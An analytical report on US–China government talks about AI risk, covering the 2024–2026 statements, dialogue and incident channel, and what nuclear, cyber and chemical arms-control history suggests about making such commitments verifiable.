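# Can US–China talks on AI risk produce verifiable commitments? Lessons from nuclear and chemical arms control

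## What the two governments have agreed on AI, and what verification means

Since late 2023 the United States and China have held occasional government talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the two countries build nearly all the most capable AI models. Officials on both sides worry about accidents, about criminals and terrorists using the models, and about what the other side's armed forces might do with them. By early December 2026 the talks had produced statements of principle, a regular dialogue, and an agreement to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They had not yet produced anything that could be verified, because neither government had accepted a limit on any AI system or a duty to declare what it has, and neither had published a way to check whether the other is keeping its commitments.

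Nuclear and chemical arms control also began without inspections. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but states did not agree on inspections until the 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 but did not let each other's inspectors into their missile bases until 1988. It is therefore not very surprising that three years of AI talks have produced no verification. Whether anyone could later verify the promises made so far depends heavily on their wording.

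### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Officials then met once, in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. The Americans came to discuss risks and misuse, and the Chinese also wanted to discuss US restrictions on technology. The delegations issued separate accounts and set no date for a second meeting.

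In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, and it remains the clearest statement on military AI that both have published. The aisafetychina newsletter credits the Geneva talks with this result and reports no formal discussion of AI risks between the two sides from then until 2026 (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

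The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems around that decision, such as early warning, communications and software that might recommend a strike. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher whose views the newsletter summarises, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He would build on Lima with more detailed, operational rules for assessing and controlling the risk, and bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia, but neither has happened.

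### Beijing and Washington

The talks restarted under President Donald Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. His remarks, reported by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), included no agenda. According to aisafetychina, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover "AI protocols" and aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He ranked them with trade and investment among the visit's most important achievements, and thought they could start within four to eight weeks. China never confirmed that timetable, and the talks took about eighteen weeks to start.

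Bessent and the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held those first talks in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence and doesn't describe what the two teams discussed. On 24 September, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that He Lifeng and Bessent were the lead officials for their sides and that this was the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultation mechanism, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

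Trade officials are an odd choice for talks on AI. Diplomats and White House security staff led the American side in Geneva, but under the new arrangement the Treasury Secretary is the main American voice on AI talks with China. His role matters because he later announced an understanding about military operations.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September, he and Trump did not sound as if they were about to announce the same policy on AI. That morning Trump wrote online that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI always under human control, as Roytburg noted. In their meeting Xi also proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI,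 according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese side followed the next day with a short notice, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two documents describe the dialogue in nearly identical words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is separate from the AI channel.

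The differences are small but worth having on record:

- The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. The Chinese notice of the same deal uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The Americans therefore speak of the SI dialogue and the Chinese of an AI dialogue.
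- In the US version the next meeting was due by November. In the Chinese version it was due in November.
- The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Berkowitz does not list this among the AI items in the American fact sheet.

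The fact sheet does not define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also points out. Berkowitz added that nobody had explained what a notification would contain. The Chinese notice devotes one sentence to the channel. The American side also did not want the dialogue to grow into much more. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

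### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the talks would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology (Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was one official's expectation, and the Chinese notice of September has no such item.

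Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but the account does not mention whether it will cover AI. A longer Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), includes the same sentence from Xi and adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

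Trump gave few details. He told NBC News that he and Xi both thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters story in the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Trump*, 2026). He also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

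A day later, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in more than one way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

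The first rule would apply even to a single drone choosing a single target, while the last would be met if a general approved the start of a campaign and left everything afterwards to software. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word both governments used at Lima, since a person who watches a screen and could in theory object is arguably involved.

Neither Chinese account of Shenzhen includes a commitment on military decisions. Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, since governments choose what goes into these accounts. Xi's line about keeping AI under human control might be the remark Bessent had in mind, but it states a general principle about AI rather than a rule about launching military operations. For now, the only source for the understanding is one American official's statement in a television interview.

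Bessent is the source for the aim of keeping models from non-state actors (in May), the exchange of testing practices (in early November), and the military rule (after Shenzhen). The Chinese texts state only broad principles, including the one item that appears only on the Chinese side, on misuse and abuse. Only the dialogue and the channel appear in both sides' accounts. Readers should probably start from those two when judging what both governments have accepted, and treat the rest as proposals until a second text confirms them.

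It is unclear whether the SI dialogue met again in November. No public report of such a round had come to light by early December, though officials could have met without announcing it, or could count their contacts in Shenzhen as a round. The lack of a report is a little surprising because China did announce a comparable meeting. Its commerce ministry said on 19 November that the Board of Trade, a joint body for arranging tariff cuts, had held its first session by video six days earlier (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

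Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as the issues awaiting them, but not AI. The United States is hosting the summit and, according to Stan, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any new text on AI would therefore more likely come from the presidents' own meeting than from the summit.

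### How strongly a promise binds

Diplomats sort promises between states by how strongly they bind. A *declaratory statement* is a public statement of intent or principle that creates no legal duty and provides no means of checking compliance. The Lima statement is an example. A *politically binding* commitment is one that governments agree on and expect each other to keep, but that nobody could enforce in law. A *legally binding* commitment is a duty under international law, usually in a treaty that each state has ratified through its own constitutional process.

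The dialogue and the incident channel are best described as politically binding, since both governments announced them in matching terms and each can fairly expect the other to take part. The understanding on military decisions is declaratory at most. Nothing between the two countries on AI is legally binding. The boundaries between these categories are somewhat unclear because the governments have published announcements and accounts of meetings rather than a signed text with a stated status.

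An agreement's legal status does not determine whether it can be verified. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a treaty but had no inspectors. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a set of political commitments that nobody signed, yet it gave international inspectors very detailed access to Iran's nuclear plants. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, which showed that political commitments lack the binding force of a treaty. So the two governments could start checking some AI promise long before they were ready for a treaty, and a treaty alone would not give them a way to check.

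### Monitoring, verification and the judgement of compliance

People often use "verification" for everything that happens between a promise and an accusation. It helps to separate the steps.

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what the other side does. *Verification* means using that information to judge whether the other side is keeping a commitment. The *judgement of compliance* is a government's official decision, after verification, on whether to call what it has found a breach.

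Suppose two states agree to keep no more than 100 missile launchers each. In monitoring, one state photographs the other's bases from space and counts 104 objects that look like launchers. In verification, analysts compare the pictures with the other state's own list and the treaty's definition of a launcher. They conclude that three of the objects are training dummies and one is probably real, so the other state probably has 101 launchers. The president and the foreign minister then decide how to respond to the probable excess of one. They may call it a violation, ask about it quietly, or let it pass because a public charge would reveal how good their satellites are. Two governments with the same photographs could reasonably decide differently.

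Each step depends on the one before it. The analysts in the example needed a number, a definition and a list to check the photographs against. If the agreement had only asked both states to show restraint in building launchers, the same photographs could not have shown whether either state had complied. Most of the US–China undertakings on AI have this problem. Intelligence agencies on both sides no doubt monitor the other's AI work closely, but they have very few specific commitments to verify it against.

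### Four questions for any commitment

To be verifiable, a commitment must make clear exactly what each side promises, what a breach would look like, who could detect it, and what would follow.

The two governments know how to write such commitments because they are doing so on trade. Under the tariff plan, each country would lower its duties on about US$30 billion of goods from the other. If a customs office charged the old rate, that would be a breach. The first importer billed would notice, and the injured government could raise its own duties again. All four questions therefore have answers, and no inspections are needed.

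The table applies the same questions to the AI undertakings. The label after each date shows how strong the undertaking is, and the wording follows the accounts above.

| Undertaking | What exactly does each side promise? | What would a breach look like? | Who could see it? | What would follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (Lima, November 2024; declaratory) | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | A system that could order a launch with no human decision | Mainly the state that built it | No agreed response |
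| SI dialogue (Washington, September 2026; politically binding) | Officials exchange views on risks and benefits, with a next round by or in November | No meeting | Both governments at once; the public only if one of them announces it | No agreed response; the other side could complain at the next summit |
| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026; politically binding) | The two governments set up a line for AI incidents, which they have not defined | No line, or silence after a serious incident | Both can see whether the line exists; silence shows only if the other side learns of the incident some other way | No agreed response |
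| Preventing misuse and abuse (Washington, September 2026; declaratory, Chinese account) | Joint prevention, with no list of forbidden uses | Impossible to say without such a list | Depends on the use | No agreed response |
| AI under human control (Xi in Washington and Shenzhen, 2026; declaratory) | A general principle for all AI | Unclear; a loss of control might be an accident and no breach at all | Probably the developer first | No agreed response |
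| Exchange of testing practices (Bessent, 10 November 2026; a US expectation) | Each side shares how it tests models before release | A side shares nothing, or only what it has already published | Both governments | No agreed response |
| Humans in military decisions (Bessent, 20 November 2026; declaratory, US account) | Either a human in every military decision or a human in launching major operations | Under the narrower version, software starting a major operation alone | The commanders of the state concerned; an opponent might only guess | No agreed response |

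The last column is nearly the same in every row, but the missing answer matters more in some rows than in others. A government that skips the dialogue loses a chance to learn something, so it has a reason to attend even if nobody would punish its absence. The military and nuclear promises require restraint. A state that secretly broke one of them might gain speed in a war, and would have little reason to stop unless it feared that the other side would notice and respond. The incident channel falls in between, because a government would want to hear about the other side's accidents but might prefer not to disclose its own.

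Before discussing sensors or inspectors, both governments would have to publish one sentence, in English and Chinese, that settles whether the military understanding covers every decision or only major operations. They did this for nuclear weapons at Lima. The sentence would leave the rule just as hard to check, but each side would at least know what it was accusing the other of.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that countries should begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system, as Roytburg recounted. Washington and Beijing have instead begun with the alerts. This is defensible because a warning line doesn't require either side to open a laboratory or give up a capability,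 but it postpones the question of who may inspect what.

According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours mutual exchange on incident reporting and on methods for evaluating models, but warns that China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her view is not official policy, but if it is close to Beijing's position, any check would have to apply in the same form to American and Chinese AI companies. The White House has so far shown no sign of wanting that.

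## Why governments issue statements before they accept binding rules

Almost everything that the United States and China have agreed on AI is *soft law*. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, use the term for rules and promises that do not legally bind a state but still change what other states expect of it. They describe a spectrum from ratified treaties, which are *hard law*, to purely political positions. The incident channel, which both governments announced, would sit a little closer to the treaty end than Bessent's remark about military decisions after Shenzhen.

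The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, as summarised by Koremenos (2014), consider an agreement softer when it is less legally binding, when its wording is less precise, and when the parties delegate fewer decisions to a court, an inspectorate or some other third party. A binding treaty can therefore still be soft in other ways. The 1992 UN climate convention is binding but quite vague, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has long annexes on particular chemicals. The US–China undertakings on AI are soft in all three ways, and nobody outside the two governments has any role in interpreting them.

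### Why a statement is easier

A statement takes much less bargaining than a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1982 and signed it in July 1991. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in shorter-range nuclear weapons. A few officials had prepared the cuts in a matter of weeks. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* (2018), Moscow and the closest US allies heard about the cuts only hours before the speech.

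A government also gives up some sovereignty when it joins a treaty, because the text often lets foreigners help judge whether the government has complied. With a statement, each government interprets its own promise. Cai Cuihong's warning that China would not accept compliance frameworks defined by the United States seems to reflect this concern about sovereignty.

Governments also hesitate to accept binding rules for a technology that changes quickly. A limit on the computing power a developer may use for one model could look sensible at signing but be far too high two years later, once developers have learned to get the same results from fewer chips. Guzman and Meyer argue that states may prefer a soft rule when they expect to want a different one later. A state can then depart from the rule openly, with little penalty, and press the others to revise it. But a state that only wants to cheat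 can depart just as easily. The argument is therefore strongest where governments worry more about outdated rules than about cheating, and that is not obviously true of military AI.

In the United States, a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, by 51 votes to 48. The US government still continued the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992.

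Guzman and Meyer think that people can overstate this obstacle. A president can also make binding agreements with simple majorities in both houses of Congress or, for some subjects, alone. The president has less room to act alone on arms control, because a 1961 US statute requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any duty to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. China's leaders have no comparable problem, since nobody expects the National People's Congress to reject a treaty that Xi wants. The Senate therefore helps explain why Washington might prefer a statement, but not why Beijing would.

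Finally, a statement lets governments postpone the argument about inspection. Inspectors who check one promise may see secrets that have nothing to do with it, so armed forces and companies resist inspection. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing within days of opening talks in 1958, but they were still arguing about inspections nearly five years later.

Guzman and Meyer add a less familiar reason: when a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but nobody gains an equal amount. When a company breaks a contract, by contrast, a court can order it to pay damages to the other company. A firmer treaty commitment deters more breaches, but it also does more damage when a breach happens anyway. Two governments that expect occasional breaches, perhaps because they read the same words differently, might reasonably choose a promise that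 does less damage when broken.

### What a statement can do without enforcement

A statement can give both sides a common reference point. The unratified SALT II treaty, which capped long-range missiles and bombers, did this. President Jimmy Carter signed it in 1979 but dropped the effort to ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not ratify it either. Guzman and Meyer recount that both sides still kept to the limits for several years, each on condition that the other did. Their satellites could count most of the missiles, and the text gave them agreed numbers and definitions, a level of detail that few soft commitments start with.

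A public promise can also make it politically harder to change course. A leader who abandons it has to explain why, and critics at home and abroad can quote the original words. Abandoning it is harder when the words are clear. Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding in one interview, so a future critic would first have to establish which one was the promise.

A joint announcement by two presidents also gives civil servants in Washington and Beijing the permission they need to spend months discussing AI accidents with a rival. Agencies can then assign staff, prepare papers and book the next meeting. The September announcement did this for the SI dialogue, even though it committed neither side to any limit.

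### The case against statements

Sceptics call such promises *cheap talk*, the game theory term for a message that the sender gives up nothing to send. On this view, a government promises what it already intended to do and stops complying when its interests change. A good record of compliance would then prove little, because the government would have behaved the same way without the promise.

A statement might do harm by taking the place of a binding rule. A government under pressure to accept limits can ease that pressure by issuing a declaration instead. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argue that hard and soft law can undermine each other as well as serve as alternatives or complements. When powerful states disagree about who would gain from a binding rule, one of them may promote a softer text to weaken the rule.

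Binding rules can also have drawbacks. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan start from some evidence that outside sanctions can crowd out voluntary compliance with private contracts, and explore whether the same could happen between states. This probably matters less for nuclear powers, which have little outside coercion to fear.

### When words change behaviour: a worked example

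Whether a statement is credible depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. Suppose the United States and China must each choose one of two lines, A or B, for AI warnings. Each gains 3 if they choose the same line and nothing otherwise. In each cell, the first number is the American gain and the second is the Chinese.

| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
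| **US uses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two governments must each choose line A or line B, and each gains 3 if they choose the same line and nothing if they don't. If both pick at random, they match half the time, so each can expect to gain 1.5. If they announce that they will use line A, each expects the other to use it and does best by using it too. The announcement raises the expected gain to 3, and neither side has a reason to break it. Game theorists call this kind of situation a *coordination problem*.

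Now suppose that each government must decide whether to field a weapon that chooses its own targets.

| | China holds back | China fields it |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US fields it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gains 5 by fielding the weapon and 3 by holding back. If China fields it, the United States gains 1 by fielding it too and 0 by holding back. Fielding is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore field the weapon and gain 1, although each would have gained 3 if both had held back, a situation known as a *prisoner's dilemma*. A joint promise to hold back does not change the payoffs in the table, so by itself it should not change what either government does.

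The promise begins to matter when a government loses something by breaking it. Let *p* be the loss if it gets caught, and *q* the chance of getting caught. If the other side is holding back, cheating brings 5 − *qp* on average and honesty brings 3, so honesty is at least as good as cheating when *qp* is at least 2.

Suppose the penalty for breaking a statement is 3 and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected penalty is 0.6, which is too small to deter a violation. A treaty might raise the penalty to 5, but if the chance of detection stays the same, the expected penalty rises only to 1. If inspections also raise the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty becomes 2.5 and both sides do better by complying. Guzman (2003) treats treaty form, dispute settlement and monitoring as separate ways to raise the expected penalty for a violation. In this example, the treaty form achieves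 little without better monitoring.

Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so a government that cheats may lose the other side's restraint in later years. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each values next year's gain at a fraction *d* of this year's. If one side cheats, the other holds back until it discovers the breach after *k* years, and then both field the weapon permanently. The total value of honesty is 3/(1 − *d*), and that of cheating is (5 − 4*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when *d*ᵏ is at least one half.

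A patient government, with *d* at 0.9, will keep its word if the other side would discover a breach within six years. A less patient government, with *d* at 0.7, will do so only if discovery would come within one year. A government that expects the next year or two to decide the AI race would have a low *d*, so slow detection would do little to deter it.

Real governments don't know these numbers, and Guzman and Meyer note that they may not be sure which game they are in. Both armed forces might think it a bad idea to let software decide on a nuclear launch, whatever the other side does. In that case, the Lima statement addressed something close to a coordination problem. The case of a drone that loses its radio link in combat is much closer to the second table, because the side whose drones can keep operating without a link may win.

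### The nuclear testing moratorium, 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The two Western governments had offered to suspend their tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped. The three governments signed no agreement and had no inspectors.

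A large nuclear test in the atmosphere would still have been very hard to hide, because it scattered radioactive debris that aircraft could collect thousands of kilometres away. Small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. The governments had also never agreed what counted as a test. During the pause, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos secretly ran a series of experiments with nuclear yields equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. American officials did not consider these to be tests, and Soviet officials could not dispute that because they did not know about the experiments.

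The moratorium lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. In late August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb. It must have been preparing for months, but the moratorium did not prohibit preparation. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later, and at the end of October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons.

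The pause ended once it no longer suited one side, which supports the sceptics, but the negotiations continued, with interruptions. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty that would ban tests everywhere except underground. The Cuban missile crisis that October made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement, and in July 1963 negotiators in Moscow finished the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect cheating with its own equipment. It left out underground tests because the governments had never agreed on how many inspections to allow.

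### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991

In his September 1991 speech, Bush said the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for fighting on the battlefield or at sea rather than for striking the other country's homeland, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He promised to act whatever Moscow did, but challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with cuts of his own, and Bush and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. The US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch describes as the largest cut in so short a time in its history.

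Both governments had reasons to act anyway. An American military staff study had found the artillery shells expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious danger. Sokov and Potter find in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's motives were very similar to Washington's. In the example's terms, neither side still gained 5 by keeping these weapons.

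Outsiders could see parts of the change. The day after the speech, crews taxied their bombers away from the alert areas at all 11 US strategic bomber bases (Koch 2012). By evening, for the first time in more than thirty years, no American bomber was on alert. Satellites could photograph the bombers, but they could not count warheads inside a Russian storehouse. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not entirely kept its promises, and the two governments had no agreed way to settle the question.

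The promises also went only part of the way towards a treaty. Koch notes that the only proposals that depended on a Soviet response were for talks and for a formal agreement on long-range weapons, which became START II. The two countries signed it in 1993, but it never entered into force. They have never had a treaty limit on tactical nuclear weapons, the main subject of the 1991 speeches. The fast voluntary cuts may have removed some of the pressure for one, although a treaty on small, easily hidden warheads would have been very difficult anyway.

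### The Clinton–Jiang non-targeting pledge, 1998

On 27 June 1998 in Beijing, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other (White House, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit*, 1998). The two sides were still negotiating the pledge two weeks earlier (Erlanger, *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*, 1998). Jiang said it showed the two countries were "partners, not adversaries" (CBS News, *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*).

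Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Clinton said the agreement would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. This was an overstatement, because removing the target coordinates from a missile changes where it would land but does not prevent a launch. Most outside experts also thought China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, in which case an accidental Chinese strike was already unlikely.

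Neither side could observe whether the other kept the pledge. Target coordinates are stored in a computer, and a crew can reload them in minutes. Even an inspector at the missile could have confirmed only what the computer held at that moment. Nobody has reported a breach, but this isn't evidence of compliance. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty made similar pledges in 2000 and again in January 2022, also without any means of checking.

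This case fits the cheap-talk view best of the five, and military AI poses a similar problem. Suppose a government promised that its weapons would fire only after a person approved the target. If the approval step were a software setting, the government could show it switched on during a visit and turn it off the next day.

### The Obama–Xi accord on commercial cyber theft, 2015

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into computers to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces.

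The best public figures on what followed come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reported that the company counted more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

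It is hard to credit the accord with most of the decline, which started in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The monthly count fell by at least 65 between April 2014 and May 2016, and about 30 of that drop came by July 2015. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. US prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in May 2014. In the weeks before Xi's visit, news reports said that Washington was preparing sanctions.

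The accord might still have had some effect through the bargaining that produced it. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that the hacking fell most steeply in the summer before the signing. Beijing may have reduced it to avoid sanctions or embarrassment during the visit, and accepted the text for the same reasons. If so, the threat of sanctions mattered more than the accord's wording.

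The break-in counts also did not quite measure whether China kept its promise. Lawfare compared the falling monthly totals with FireEye's separate list of victims, which still included semiconductor firms, high-tech companies and an American healthcare organisation after the accord. FireEye found 13 groups breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Some of the files they sought, such as designs for navigation systems, could have helped either a weapons programme or a commercial rival. FireEye acknowledged that it often could not tell these purposes apart without seeing how the thieves used the data, so a victim could detect a break-in and still not know whether China had broken the accord.

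American prosecutors later brought charges over conduct that continued after the signing. In November 2017 they accused three men linked to a Guangzhou security firm of hacks that included stealing business files from the navigation company Trimble in January 2016. They did not allege that the Chinese government had ordered the theft. In December 2018 they charged two more men, who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, over a hacking campaign that continued into that year. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this activity violated China's commitment, and Beijing rejected the accusation.

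The 2015 US–China accord gave Rosenstein a standard to cite, and G20 leaders had adopted a similar rule in November 2015. But neither government proposed turning the accord into a treaty, and it contained no procedure for deciding who was right in a dispute.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons, 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They had been discussing the subject for more than ten years.

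The proposals became weaker as the meeting approached. In October, a group of seven states asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, in 2027. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a compromise that moved the deadline to 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans. Early on 21 November, after negotiating through the night, the member states gave a group of government experts two years to draft an "instrument". They put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

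The conference works by consensus, so a few states could block what most others wanted. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward in a press release (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

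Both reactions are reasonable. The decision gives officials a task and a deadline, and anyone will be able to see whether the experts meet and produce a text. But no state has promised to give up any weapon, and even if the text becomes binding, someone watching a drone strike usually can't tell whether a person approved the target.

The talks also offer some support for Shaffer and Pollack's argument that soft law can rival hard law. On 20 November, while American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a mandate for a binding treaty, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI. He claimed only an understanding, so his remark did not contradict the American position. But a government that wants to avoid a treaty could argue that such an understanding makes one unnecessary.

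### When a statement has led to a binding rule

Only the testing moratorium led to a treaty that entered into force. One success is weak evidence for a general rule, but comparing it with the other four cases helps to show which of its features were unusual.

The first was that each side could see most of what the other had promised not to do. Radioactive debris crossed borders, unlike target coordinates or a hacker's motives. The moratorium would probably have been much less useful to the negotiators if it had covered only something they could not detect, such as weapons design.

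The governments also kept negotiators working on a treaty throughout, so a draft was ready when the politics changed. The 2015 cyber accord set up regular meetings between ministers, but they had no mandate to write a treaty. The Geneva experts now have a mandate to write a text, but they don't know what legal force it will have. The SI dialogue holds meetings, but no one has announced a text for it to work on.

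Both sides also had to find the rule acceptable in practice. By 1963 American and Soviet weapons designers could test underground, so they could keep developing new weapons without atmospheric tests. Allowing underground tests made the treaty possible, though much less ambitious than the ban the talks had set out to achieve. The governments banned only the tests they could verify without inspectors.

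These early steps do not guarantee that inspections will follow quickly. Nearly seventy years passed between the Geneva Protocol and a chemical weapons treaty with inspections. The nuclear testing moratorium led to a treaty in under five years because the three governments did not wait to agree on inspections. A ban on underground tests, which needed inspectors, was not ready for signature until 1996 and had still not entered into force thirty years later.

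## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is a *confidence-building measure*, a step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting what either side may build. Cold War hotlines and advance notices of missile tests are older examples. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the channel, as announced, has no means of enforcement or verification and is therefore not arms control. But the United States and the Soviet Union could quite easily check each other's compliance with some notification duties, because they had chosen to report things that the other side could also see.

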